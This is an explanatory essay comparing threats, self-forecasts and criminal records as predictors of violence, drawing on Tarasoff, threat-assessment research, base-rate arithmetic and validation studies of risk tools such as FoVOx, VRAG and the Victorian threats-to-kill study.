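# Stated intentions and prior actions as predictors of future harmful conduct

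## What is being compared, and how the accuracy of a forecast is measured

Forecasting harmful conduct means estimating how likely someone is to hurt another person within a given period. Psychiatrists make such estimates when they admit or discharge patients, judges when they commit or sentence people, and police officers when someone reports a threat. They have two broad sources of evidence: what the person has said about the future, and the person's prior conduct, meaning what others know the person did before the forecast. Developers of AI language models face a similar problem, since they can ask a model what it would do and also inspect what it did.

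Stated intentions and prior actions can support different forecasts. Suppose a police officer has to assess two men and has time to monitor only one. The first has no convictions but has told his former business partner that he will kill him. The second has four convictions for assault, the most recent from two years ago, but promises that he is done with violence.

People who think prior conduct is the best predictor would watch the man with the assaults. Others treat a threat as strong evidence in its own right, and they would watch the man who made it even if his record is clean, because he knows things about himself that are not in any file. A third view is that words count mainly together with preparation, so the officer should first find out whether the man who made the threat has bought a gun or learned where his partner parks.

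Real cases can include conflicting statements of intent. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered a complaint by the parents of a murdered woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They alleged that Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman whom the therapist could readily have identified as Tatiana. The therapist asked the campus police to help confine him. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her that October. Advice to take his words seriously would have been poor guidance for the officers, who had both his threat and his promise to consider.

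### Kinds of statement and kinds of conduct

A threat is a statement, made to the target or to others, that the speaker will do harm. Leakage means disclosing to a third party, deliberately or not, an intention to harm a particular target. The term comes from threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack on a particular target. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) counts diaries, videos and internet posts as leakage, as well as conversation. The two categories overlap. A man who tells a friend that he will kill his boss has both made a threat and leaked his intention, and what Poddar told his therapist was also leakage. The distinction between leakage and a threat made directly to the target still matters, because someone who threatens a target directly may want to cause fear or win a concession rather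 than commit violence, while someone who leaks an intention may never have meant it for anyone who could act on it.

A self-forecast is a person's own estimate of how likely they are to behave in a given way. People rarely give one unless asked. A reassurance is a statement that suggests harm is less likely, such as a denial, an expression of remorse or a promise like the one Poddar made to the officers.

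Prior conduct also needs to be divided into earlier instances of the feared harm, other offences, and preparation for the act. The American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* (2012) cites criminological research that finds little specialisation among offenders. A record of the same harm may therefore not be much more informative than a record of other offences, and a past assault is a poor guide to the nature and severity of any later offence.

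Preparation for an attack is part of what Meloy and O'Toole call "pathway" behaviour, which also includes research, planning and the start of the attack itself. Before the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, for example, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold recruited a friend to buy them a semi-automatic pistol. Acts like this tend to be recent and tied to one target, whereas convictions may be ten years old and unrelated to the present quarrel. Some preparatory acts are legal on their own.

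Four kinds of statement and three kinds of conduct make twelve possible comparisons, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. The answer also depends on the type of harm. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) brings together six studies of people who pursued public figures, in which those who made no threats were more likely to try to approach. That finding concerns approaches to public figures, not violence against people close to the speaker. Meloy and O'Toole note that direct threats predict violence better the more intimate the relationship between speaker and target. Clinicians do not have to choose between statements and conduct, since the American Psychiatric Association lists both prior violence and intention to harm as risk factors in general psychiatric settings.

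Words and deeds also overlap, because a threat can itself be a crime. In March 2026 a Michigan court sentenced a man to between 87 and 240 months for threatening to shoot the judge who had earlier sent him to prison, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Rochester Man Sentenced for Threatening Macomb County Circuit Court Judge* (2026). In the Australian state of Victoria, a threat to kill is an offence only if it frightens the victim, as Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) explain in *Threats to kill*. Menacing language does not always create liability. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, describes the case of Charles Evers, who led a boycott of white-owned businesses in 1969 and warned a crowd that boycott-breakers would have their necks broken. The business owners sued, but the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected his speeches, relying on the lack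 of any finding that violence had followed them.

The same threat can therefore enter a study as a statement, as a prior offence or as the harm to be forecast. The V-RISK-Y, a checklist for young psychiatric inpatients, has an item on violent threats, and the main outcome in *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* combines threats and violence. If a checklist predicts such an outcome well, part of the reason may be that young people who had made threats before made them again.

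### Base rates and measures of accuracy

The base rate is the share of a group that does the harmful act within a stated period. Any forecast has to start from the base rate, because it is the probability a forecaster would assign to a member of the group before learning anything else about him.

A predictor then divides the group into people it flags and people it does not. Sensitivity is the share flagged among people who go on to do harm, and specificity is the share left unflagged among people who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to do harm. Sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, but a forecaster knows only who was flagged and needs to know what they will do.

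In an invented example, 20,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 say during one year that they will carry out an attack. Ten people carry one out that year, including 8 who had said they would. Stated intentions therefore preceded the attacks of 80% of the attackers, although only 0.04% of the people who stated an intention went on to attack.

| Invented population | Attacked | Did not attack | Total |
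|---|---|---|---|
| Said so beforehand | 8 | 19,992 | 20,000 |
| Said nothing | 2 | 979,998 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Speakers attack at a rate of 8 in 20,000, or 0.04%, and people who said nothing attack at a rate of 2 in 980,000. A speaker is therefore about 196 times as likely to attack. Of the 10 attackers, 8 were speakers, yet 99.96% of speakers never attack anyone. Using one of these facts to refute the other is a mistake, because the first is a proportion of the 10 attackers and the second is a proportion of the 20,000 speakers.

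Treated as a predictor, the statement has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, which sounds excellent. Its positive predictive value is 0.04%. The link between these numbers is Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the 2% of harmless people who made such a statement far outnumber the 80% of attackers who did. The statement raises the estimated probability of an attack forty-fold, but only to 1 in 2,500. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on what the forecaster plans to do, since it may justify a phone call but could hardly justify confining someone to a locked ward.

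The figure of 20,000 speakers is made up but not implausible. Warren and colleagues cite crime surveys in which 1.5% to 2% of people report having been threatened in the previous year in a way that frightened them. Those surveys count people who received threats rather than people who made them, and only about 30% of the recipients told the police.

The same arithmetic applies to real instruments at less extreme base rates. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is an actuarial tool, meaning that it combines fixed items into a score by a fixed rule. The American Psychiatric Association gives it a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63. If 100 of 1,000 patients will be violent, the VRAG flags 73 of them, along with 333 of the 900 who will not be. About 18% of those flagged turn violent, so a hospital that detained everyone flagged would hold five or six people for each one whose violence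 it prevented. If the outcome is assault with a weapon or serious injury, which 3.6% of patients in one large American study committed over six months, the hospital would hold 15 people for each one. The association calculates that a 20% gain in sensitivity would reduce the 15 only to 13.

A high base rate flatters a predictor in the same way that a low one embarrasses it. Warren and colleagues followed 613 Victorians convicted of threats to kill and built a statistical model of who was later convicted of violence. Its sensitivity was 67% and its specificity 71%, much the same overall as the figures for the VRAG, but its positive predictive value was 64%. The difference lies almost entirely in the group, of whom more than four in ten acquired a further conviction for violence within ten years. (The model was also tested on the people from whom it was built, which, as Warren and colleagues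 acknowledge, tends to make such a model look better than it is.)

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the base rate, and they usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen person who later does harm above a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.70 to 0.79 is acceptable and 0.80 to 0.89 is good.

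The AUC is useful for comparing predictors but nearly useless for deciding what to do about a person. In the invented population, the statement has an AUC of 0.89, at the top of the "good" band, yet it produces 2,499 false alarms for each attacker. This limitation matters more because studies don't routinely report the other measures. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. Only nine gave any figure for sensitivity, specificity or predictive value. Only one reported calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates (for example, whether about 20% of the people a tool puts at a 20% risk turn out to be violent). For violent reoffending, the four tools with enough good studies had pooled AUCs from 0.64 to 0.72.

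The last measure, incremental validity, is the most relevant to comparing stated intentions with prior actions. It is the accuracy that a predictor adds to what is already known from others. In the invented example, suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 speakers have an earlier conviction for violence, and that 6 of the 8 attackers who spoke are among them. Speakers with a record then attack at a rate of 0.3% and speakers without one at about 0.01%, so the record adds a good deal of accuracy to a forecast based on statements alone. If the 8 attackers had been spread proportionally between speakers with and without a record, the record would have added nothing, however well it predicted violence in the general population. The comparison also has to test whether a threat adds accuracy when the forecaster already knows the person's record.

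### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how well stated intentions and prior conduct predict harm, a researcher needs data on both from the same people. If the AUC for threats comes from one study and the AUC for criminal records from another, the difference between them may be due to differences between the groups studied. A predictor that works well among psychiatric inpatients, for example, may do badly among stalkers.

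Statements and prior actions also have to be on record before the outcome. After Columbine, investigators searched Harris's bedroom and found videotapes and writings that set out the plan in detail. Teenagers who never shot anyone don't get searched this way, so any similar material they have goes unfound. Meloy and O'Toole limit their definition of leakage to what professionals could have discovered before the act. This is the right rule, but a researcher who works backwards from an attack still has to guess what they could have discovered. Meloy and O'Toole acknowledge that the leakage studies available to them had no comparison groups. Such studies can estimate how many attackers revealed their intentions beforehand, but not how many people who reveal such intentions go on to attack. Adding a separately collected group of harmless people solves only part of the problem, because the proportion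 of attackers in the sample then depends on how many people the researcher chose for each group. Ogonah and colleagues excluded studies of that design because they cannot yield absolute risk.

The follow-up must also be the same in length and in what counts as harm, because two months of patients' own reports and ten years of convictions measure different things. The studies in Ogonah and colleagues' review followed people for between three months and 16 years, and nearly all of them counted recorded offences, which leave out a good deal of violence.

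A forecast can prompt an intervention that prevents the harm it predicted, which makes the forecast look wrong. If the police respond to a threat and prevent the violence, the threat counts as a false alarm in the data. The American Psychiatric Association describes the same effect in hospitals, where a clinician who sees a high risk is obliged to intervene. Forecasts based on prior conduct have a similar problem, because people with long records tend to get long sentences and have fewer chances to offend while in prison. To address this, Warren and colleagues excluded people imprisoned for the original offence from their analysis of risk factors.

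*The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* (2013) comes close to the right design. In 2002 and 2003, interviewers met 86 high-risk inpatients who had both a mental disorder and a substance use disorder. They completed two brief risk tools for each patient and asked the patient to rate, from 0 to 5, how concerned a therapist should be that the patient might be violent in the next two months. Two months after discharge, they traced 63 of the patients, ten of whom had been seriously violent. The patients' own ratings had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the tools. Half of the seriously violent patients had given a rating of 3 or more, and 31% of all patients who gave such a rating were seriously violent. Adding the patients' ratings to the tools improved the prediction, but adding the tools to the ratings did not.

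These results rest on only ten violent patients. The gap between 0.74 and 0.59 could be chance (p = 0.13), and 27% of the sample had been lost by the follow-up. A small pilot of the V-RISK-Y, *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, is less encouraging. The checklist's ten items had an AUC of 0.787, and adding the adolescent's or parent's own assessment of the risk changed it only to 0.783. Of the individual items, only the one on violent threats stayed significant after controls for age, sex and length of stay. The AUCs had such wide margins of error that the full checklist could have been anywhere from barely better than chance to nearly perfect.

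The adult study has another weakness as a comparison of statements with prior conduct. Its tools combine a history of violence with other items such as age, recent substance abuse and anger, so outperforming them does not show that statements predict violence better than prior conduct alone. And because 80% of the patients had been arrested before, an arrest record does little to distinguish the violent patients from the rest. Similarly, everyone in Warren and colleagues' sample had made a threat, so the sample cannot show how much a threat adds to a forecast.

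## The view that prior conduct is the best predictor

People who would have the officer watch the man with four assault convictions give three reasons for trusting the record. The simplest is that a record is harder to fake than a statement. Anyone can make a threat or a promise in a few seconds, and a patient who wants to go home usually knows which answers will get him there. Hardly anyone would go through four assaults, with the fights, arrests and perhaps years in prison that follow, to seem more dangerous than he is. Looking safer is almost as hard. A violent man can behave well for the month before a hearing, but he would have to go ten years without hurting anyone to build a ten-year peaceful record.

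Another reason for this view is that victims, police officers and courts produce the record of prior conduct, so a forecaster does not have to depend on the honesty or self-knowledge of the person being assessed. Two assessors who read the same file should also count the same convictions.

The last reason is that prior conduct can predict future conduct even when its causes are unknown. A man may have hit four people because he drinks, because he hears insults in neutral remarks, because his friends admire it, or out of habit. A forecaster who doesn't know which of these is true can still expect more assaults, as long as the cause remains. Someone stating an intention can report only the causes he knows about, and people seldom say in advance that they will lose their temper.

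### How an actuarial tool turns a record into a probability

The Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford tool (FoVOx) estimates the chance that a patient leaving a secure hospital will commit a violent crime within one or two years. Its developers built it from data on 2,248 Swedish patients (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*). *Agression and violent behaviour risk assessment* (Marinho and Almeida, 2021) lists its 12 items.

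| FoVOx item | Does it record an act? |
|---|---|
| Previous violent crime | Yes |
| Previous serious violent crime | Yes |
| Drug use disorder at admission or discharge | Partly (a diagnosis that rests on drug use) |
| Drug use disorder at any time in life | Partly |
| Alcohol use disorder at admission or discharge | Partly |
| Personality disorder at discharge | Partly (a diagnosis that rests on long-standing behaviour) |
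| Main diagnosis at discharge | No |
| Sex | No |
| Age | No |
| Employment at admission | No |
| Five or more earlier hospital stays | No |
| Current stay of more than a year | No |

No item in FoVOx records a statement about the future. But only two items record earlier violence, and half are not about conduct at all, so evidence that FoVOx works only partly supports the view that prior conduct is the best predictor.

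Each item has a weight, which the developers estimated from how soon patients with and without it offended again. A calculator adds up the weights that apply to the patient, giving a score L, and converts the score into a probability:

risk by time t = 1 − S(t)^exp(L)

Here S(t) is the share of patients with a score of zero who would not yet have offended at time t. Because the score is in an exponent, each item multiplies the rate of offending by a fixed number, its hazard ratio. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) gives these ratios for a revised version, FoVOx2. A history of violent offending has the largest, 3.9, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.8 to 8.3. Leaving hospital on clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, has a ratio of 0.3.

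A hypothetical patient has no violent history, is not on clozapine, and has a two-year risk of 5% based on his other items. If he had a violent history, his risk would be 1 − 0.95^3.9, or about 18%. If he were also discharged on clozapine, the exponent would fall to 3.9 × 0.3 = 1.17 and the risk to about 6%. The calculation uses neither the assessor's impression of him nor anything he says about his plans.

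### What the recidivism studies found

Gendreau, Goggin and Little (1996), in *Predicting Adult Offender Recidivism*, pooled 131 studies that collected data on offenders and then followed them for at least six months as adults. The studies, from 1970 to 1994, yielded 1,141 correlations between a predictor and recidivism, defined as a new arrest, conviction, imprisonment or parole violation.

No single predictor had a higher mean correlation with recidivism than adult criminal history, at 0.18. This correlation is modest: if half of a group has a criminal history and half of the group reoffends, it means that 59% of those with a history reoffend, compared with 41% of those without. But 0.18 is still well above the correlations for intelligence (0.07), parents' social class (0.06) and personal distress such as anxiety or low self-esteem (0.05).

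Three other predictors tied with criminal history at 0.18: antisocial personality, criminal companions, and what Gendreau and colleagues call "criminogenic needs", which covers attitudes favourable to crime and behaviour at work and in education. This evidence therefore doesn't support the strict claim that criminal history is the best single predictor.

Scales that combine several predictors did better, with a mean correlation of 0.30. The Salient Factor Score, a short scale made almost entirely of criminal history items, had a mean correlation of 0.29, and the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) had 0.35. *The Predictive Accuracy of the LSI-R in Female Forensic Inpatients* describes the LSI-R as having 54 items in ten areas of life, including money, housing, friends and leisure. The differences among the risk scales were not statistically significant, though by another measure the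 LSI-R would outperform the Salient Factor Score about two times in three. A brief list of past offences therefore provides most of the predictive accuracy of a survey of the offender's whole life.

Few of those 131 studies predicted violence specifically. In *The efficacy of violence prediction*, Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) compared nine tools for predicting violence, using 28 reports that had each tried more than one tool so that they could compare tools within the same samples. All nine predicted violence about equally well, with moderate accuracy. They concluded that the nine are "essentially interchangeable" for prediction alone, and that none is accurate enough to be the sole basis for preventive detention.

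They found one exception among the tools' subscales, the personality part of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which covers traits such as glibness, callousness and lack of guilt. Among men, it predicted violence no better than chance. This supports the view that conduct is the better guide, since the personality part is less directly about what a man has done than the checklist's other part, which covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life.

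Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005), in *A Coffee Can, factor analysis, and prediction of antisocial behavior*, offer an explanation for why nine tools with different items do equally well. They pooled the items of four instruments, among them the PCL-R, the LSI-R and the VRAG, and drew items at random to make new scales. The original instruments predicted failure after release no better than these random scales. If almost any handful of items works as well as any other, the items are probably all rough measures of one thing, a general tendency to get into trouble. This fits the argument that prior conduct reflects the combined effect of its causes, so people can use it to predict without identifying them. It also suggests that tool developers' theories about which items belong together added little accuracy.

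Accuracy has not changed much in newer validation studies. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies of tools that inform sentencing. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.75. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, and both concerned the Static-99, a scale for people convicted of sexual offences. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the scale predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. A tool like this might rank men by risk roughly correctly but still give a judge probabilities nearly double the true ones.

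FoVOx has a better result on this point. Sivak and colleagues applied the original version to 767 patients whom Swedish courts had sentenced to forensic psychiatric care and who left that care between 2014 and 2023. Of these patients, 118 (15.4%) acquired a new conviction for violence during the follow-up. The AUC was 0.69 at one year and 0.71 at two, down from 0.77 in the group that the developers had used to build the tool. Predicted risks were close to actual rates, a little too high for the riskiest patients at one year and a little too low overall at two. (Two of the five researchers had helped to develop FoVOx, and Fazel and colleagues found that tools tend to look better when their developers take part in the test.)

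A well-calibrated tool may still make few confident forecasts. Most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, and few were above 20%. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 discharged patients will commit a violent offence within two years, about the reconviction rate that Ogonah and colleagues cite. Based on the two-year figures from Sweden, a hospital that flagged every patient with a predicted risk above 5% would identify 108 of those 120, but would also flag 572 of the 880 who will not offend. With a 20% threshold, it would flag 26 of the 120 and 62 of the others. Nearly a third of these 88 patients would be violent, but the hospital would miss 94 violent patients.

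One difficulty is that most forensic patients already have a violent record, so the record does little to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues report that 82% of the patients in FoVOx's development sample had such a record.

### Where a record can mislead

A criminal record lists what the police detected and the courts accepted, so it depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Uneven policing may make the record a worse predictor, but it can also make the record look more predictive than it is, because nearly all studies use official records to measure the outcome too.

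Differences in police recording can make past conduct seem to predict future conduct when it doesn't. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 men, every one with a 20% chance of committing an assault in any year regardless of what he did the year before. If the police record half of the assaults in one district and a tenth in the other, then in the pooled data 8.7% of the men with a record from the first year acquire another in the second, compared with 5.8% of the men without one. A record seems to raise the risk by half, but only because men with records are more likely to live in the district where the police record more assaults.

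The real figures are consistent with such an effect. When Gendreau and colleagues weighted their correlations by sample size, race had a correlation of 0.17 with recidivism, the same as adult criminal history. A study that measures reoffending only through official records cannot show how much of the correlation with race comes from differences in conduct and how much from differences in policing, prosecution or poverty.

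Defenders of using criminal records reply that serious violence is harder to overlook than petty theft, that a conviction requires more than an officer's suspicion, and that the choice of measure hardly matters. For the last point they can cite Gendreau and colleagues, who found mean correlations between 0.13 and 0.19 whether the outcome was arrest, conviction, imprisonment or parole violation. But all four measures come from the criminal justice system, so their agreement does not answer the objection. Violence that researchers learn about from other sources would be a better test. Only three of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed used reports from patients or people who knew them.

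A more recent result helps defenders of this view. The Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) estimates the risk of violence over 12 months among people with severe mental illness. Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, cite a validation in which the outcome included violence that involved a weapon, caused an injury or led to contact with the police. The AUC was 0.75, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 66%. So a tool can keep its accuracy when the outcome is broader than convictions. However, OxMIV has 16 predictors, including age and past drug misuse, so this result does not show how well a person's record alone would have predicted violence.

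A record is also little use for predicting the conduct of someone who has none, and every violent offender had a first offence. Recidivism research doesn't address this problem, because it starts with people who have already offended. People who hold the view have two answers. First, a clean record is itself informative, because most people who have one will never seriously hurt anybody. Second, prior conduct includes much that never reaches a court. Gendreau and colleagues counted aggression and behaviour problems at home and at school as part of a person's history before adulthood, and that history had a mean correlation of 0.13 with adult recidivism.

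These answers are sound for large groups but weaker for the man who has threatened his former partner. If nobody recorded how he behaved at school, a forecaster who uses conduct alone has to give him the base rate for men of his age. That estimate will be about right for most men with clean records, but it ignores his threat. A tool such as OxMIV can produce a more specific figure for people without convictions. Clinicians in two English services used it for patients with early psychosis, and they had already noted a need related to violence in only 36% of 141 assessments. But for a patient with no history of violence, the figure comes from facts such as age and drug misuse, so it depends little on the principle that past violence predicts future violence.

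Another complaint is that past facts cannot show whether an offender has changed. Someone convicted in 2015 will still have that conviction in 2035, and as Gendreau and colleagues point out, a scale made of fixed items gives the same score on retesting however much the offender has changed. Zhong and colleagues reported a similar complaint from 11 Chinese clinicians, who compared FoVOx scores with their own judgement of 101 patients. In 30 cases the clinicians thought the score was not wholly accurate. They wanted items on response to medication, family support, and whether the trigger for the violence had gone away. One patient's victim had owed him money. FoVOx counts that crime in the same way as an attack on a stranger, although the patient's future risk might depend on whether anyone else owes him money. Nobody followed up these patients, so it is unknown whether the clinicians or the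 scores were more accurate.

In tests, current information has added less to predictions based on past conduct than critics of those predictions suggest. The HCR-20 is a checklist with ten historical items and ten on the patient's present state and future circumstances. In the pooled results of Ogonah and colleagues, the historical items alone had an AUC of 0.72 and the whole checklist 0.69. The margins of error overlap and the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference is not good evidence that the other ten items make predictions worse, but there is also no sign that they improve them.

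FoVOx2, which takes account of clozapine and further diagnoses, improved on its predecessor with an AUC of 0.77, but Sivak and colleagues measured this in the same patients whose data they had used to build the model. A similar measure that corrects for this advantage gave 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the original. Gendreau and colleagues found that changeable predictors did slightly better on average than fixed ones, 0.15 against 0.12, but most of the studies had measured the changeable predictors only once. Very few had carried out the real test, which is to check whether a change in an offender's attitudes or circumstances predicted a change in his behaviour.

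The view is weakest when the harm is rare and grave. Prediction tools are built from recorded outcomes, most of which are not murders. In the Swedish study, "violent crime" included everything from homicide to unlawful threats and harassment, so a patient with a 20% risk of violent crime may have a far smaller risk of seriously injuring anyone. Defenders of the view reply that offenders rarely specialise, which would make common offences a fair guide to uncommon ones. They can also point to a study, cited by Gendreau and colleagues, in which scores on the LSI-R, a tool for general reoffending, had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on the PCL-R, which assessors often use for violence. This shows that the two tools rank offenders in much the same order, but not that either can identify the few who will kill. Gendreau and colleagues themselves note that sexual violence has different predictors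 from other violence.

Even if common violence predicted the rare kind equally well, the low base rate would limit what a forecaster could do with that information. If a violent history raised the risk of a planned killing by a factor of 3.9, the figure FoVOx2 gives for violent crime in general, the risk would rise from a base rate of 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 26,000.

### Whether statements were ever in the contest

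None of this research compared people's records with what they said they were going to do. Gendreau and colleagues sorted their predictors into 18 categories, none of which covers threats, stated intentions, self-forecasts or promises. The closest item is antisocial attitudes, which they placed among the criminogenic needs, a category that tied with criminal record as a predictor. The LSI-R also has a section on attitudes and values. Assessors learn about attitudes partly from what offenders say, so the research did take some speech into account. But an offender who expresses contempt for the law in an interview has not stated an intention to attack a particular person.

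The other studies have the same gap. FoVOx has no item on statements, although a conviction for an unlawful threat may count as a previous violent crime, in which case the threat is treated as an act. The coffee can experiment could draw only items from existing instruments. The nine tools may have tied because violence is only moderately predictable from any information, or because they all use much the same information and a different kind would predict better. Comparing the tools with one another cannot show which explanation is right.

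Researchers more likely left out patients' statements for convenience than because the statements had no predictive value. Sivak and colleagues took their predictors from national registers, which hold convictions, diagnoses and prescriptions but not what a patient told a nurse, and they left out of FoVOx2 anything they considered hard to assess reliably in routine practice. That is a sensible way to build a quick and cheap tool, but it means that the record came out ahead without being compared with statements that weren't on file.

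In a small study of high-risk inpatients, the patients' ratings of themselves did at least as well as two brief risk tools. That study cannot outweigh correlations from tens of thousands of offenders, but those correlations are not evidence against its finding, because the larger studies did not include self-ratings.

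## The view that threats and self-forecasts are strong evidence

People who treat threats as strong evidence argue that the speaker knows things that aren't in a file. A man who threatens to kill his former business partner knows how angry he is, whether he has thought about where and how to do it, and what he will be free to do next week. His threat is also current, whereas a conviction may be years old, and it names a target, so an officer knows whom to protect.

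Critics of the view object that people can make threats without risking anything. Its defenders reply that making a threat can be risky, since it puts the target on guard and can lead to a visit from the police. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone planning an attack risks even more by announcing it. That may be why threats are such a poor guide to who will approach a public figure.

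Self-forecasts need a slightly different defence, because a person can predict that he will harm someone without intending to. A patient who wishes nobody harm may still know that he hits people when he is drunk and that he will be drinking by Friday, and he may say so if a clinician asks.

A threat could predict violence for two reasons. The speaker may be reporting a plan, in which case the violence should be directed at the person he named. Or the threat may be a symptom of rage, drunkenness or illness that makes him more dangerous to everyone around him. A forecaster can use the threat either way, but only the first reason fits the argument that the speaker has private knowledge of what he will do.

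### What followed convictions for threats to kill

When Warren and colleagues wrote, much of the clinical literature held that death threats did not predict violence, and none of the main actuarial tools included them. They identified all 668 people whom the courts of Victoria convicted of threats to kill in 1993 and 1994, traced 613 of them, and searched the police database for new convictions up to 2004. Most had made the threat out loud and to someone they knew. The target was a partner or relative in 38% of cases, an acquaintance or co-worker in 36%, and a stranger in 6%.

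Within ten years, 44.4% of the 613 people had a new conviction for violence, which covered assault, causing injury, rape, murder and attempted murder. Nineteen people (3%) had a conviction for homicide and another eight for attempted murder. Warren and colleagues put the homicide rate at more than 100 times the rate expected by chance. The true rate of violence must have been higher, because many assaults never lead to a conviction.

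Most of the violence was against people other than the one threatened. In 85 cases (13.9%) the threatener offended again against the person he had threatened, but only 61 of these, about 10% of the sample, were killings, attempted murders, assaults or rapes. The others included stalking and further death threats. More than three-quarters of the people later convicted of violence therefore had no conviction for attacking the person they had threatened. Threateners killed five of the original targets, so at least 14 of the 19 people convicted of homicide had killed someone else.

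These figures support the idea that a threat is a symptom of general dangerousness. Deaths among the threateners also support it. Sixteen killed themselves during the follow-up, nearly as many as killed another person, and three were murdered. An older study that Warren and colleagues cite, of 100 psychiatric patients referred for making death threats, had a similar pattern after five years, with three homicides and four suicides. People who threaten to kill are evidently in trouble that can end in suicide or their own murder, as well as in killing someone else.

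Some evidence still supports the idea that threats reflect plans. Five deaths among 613 targets is 0.8%, and very few people have close to that chance of being killed by one particular acquaintance. Warren and colleagues also mention an unpublished study of all homicides in Victoria over a similar period, in which homicide victims were significantly more likely to have an earlier death threat from their killer recorded in the police database. So a threat raises the danger to the person named by a large factor, from a very low starting point, and also raises the danger to others.

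The 44.4% rate of later violence may not apply to threats in general, because the sample includes only cases in which a victim was frightened enough to go to the police, the police laid a charge and a court convicted. Only about 30% of people who receive frightening threats report them. If no violence had followed any unreported threat, and nearly every report had led to a conviction, the rate would be about 13% (44.4% of 30%), which is a rough lower limit. Warren and colleagues say that most complaints about a threat on its own did end in conviction at the time, but the assumption is less safe for other complaints. A 13% rate of violent conviction would be high for a whole population, but it would still mean that most people who make a frightening threat are not later convicted of violence.

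### Whether a threat adds anything to the record

The officer already knows each man's record, so he needs to know what the threat adds to it. Without a comparison group of people with similar records who had made no threat, the high rates in Victoria could simply reflect the kind of people who get convicted of threats.

People who make threats tend to have criminal records. Barnes, Gordon and Hudson (2001), in *Crime of Threatening to Kill*, reviewed the files of 102 New Zealand defendants charged with threatening to kill or seriously injure someone. Of these, 71.6% had a previous conviction and 63.7% had a recorded history of violence. In San Francisco, therapists can limit their legal liability for a patient's violence by warning the target and notifying the police. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined the 337 notifications that police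 received over five years. Of the patients who made threats, 51% had been arrested before.

The Sentencing Advisory Council's press release *Threat Offences a Warning Sign of Ongoing and Future Offending* (2021) reports that 58% of people sentenced for a threat offence in Victoria were sentenced again within three years, for any offence, compared with a state average of 28%. The council concluded that the justice system should treat threats as a serious risk factor separate from physical violence. But it also found that threat offenders had exceptionally high rates of earlier offending, and that the average threat case involved almost eight offences. Such a group would probably reoffend often even if threats had no predictive value of their own.

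Warren and colleagues could at least separate threats that stood more or less alone from threats that accompanied worse offences, again leaving out people who went to prison for the original offence. Among the 207 people whose threat was the main or only offence, 68 (32.9%) later acquired a conviction for violence. Among those whose threat was a minor part of more serious offending, the figure was 145, or 49.5%. (The paper gives the size of this second group as 213, which must be a misprint. The group began with 369 people, of whom 76 went to prison, leaving 293, and the percentages fit 293. The number 213 is the total of violent reoffenders in the two groups together.)

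What a person did alongside the threat therefore mattered a good deal, as people who trust prior conduct would expect. But homicide rates were almost equal, at 2.4% where the threat was the main offence and 2.7% where it was not. Five and eight people, respectively, committed homicide, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

#### The finding that a record lowered the risk

The strangest result in the Victorian study is that, among people not imprisoned for the threat, those with earlier convictions were much less likely to be violent later (odds ratio 0.23). If 60% of the people without a record turned violent, this ratio would mean that about 26% of those with a record did. The ratio was 0.19 where the threat was the main or only offence. Warren and colleagues concluded that a threatener's peaceful past "can no longer be a source of reassurance".

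If this result is right, it reverses the usual advice for people who have made threats, and the officer should worry more about the man because he has no convictions. But the result contradicts almost everything else known about reoffending, which raises the question of how it came about.

The way people got into the sample may explain part of the finding. Suppose that a record makes no difference to what a threatener does next, that 10% of threats are serious, and that violence follows 60% of the serious threats and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that courts convict men with a record for any threat, but convict men without one only when the threat is serious. Of the convicted men, 24% of those with a record would then turn violent, compared with 60% of those without. The odds ratio would be 0.21, close to the real one, even though the record had no effect. Actual courts can't be this selective,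 but a milder version of the same bias could still contribute.

The data may also contain an error. In the same analysis, the odds of violence fell by about 7% for each additional year of age at first conviction. People without an earlier conviction were first convicted at the time of the threat, when the average age in the sample was 31. People with earlier convictions must have been younger when they were first convicted. The result for age therefore suggests that a record should raise the risk, while the result for prior convictions suggests that it should lower it. Both results can be true, but only if the pattern of offending was unusual.

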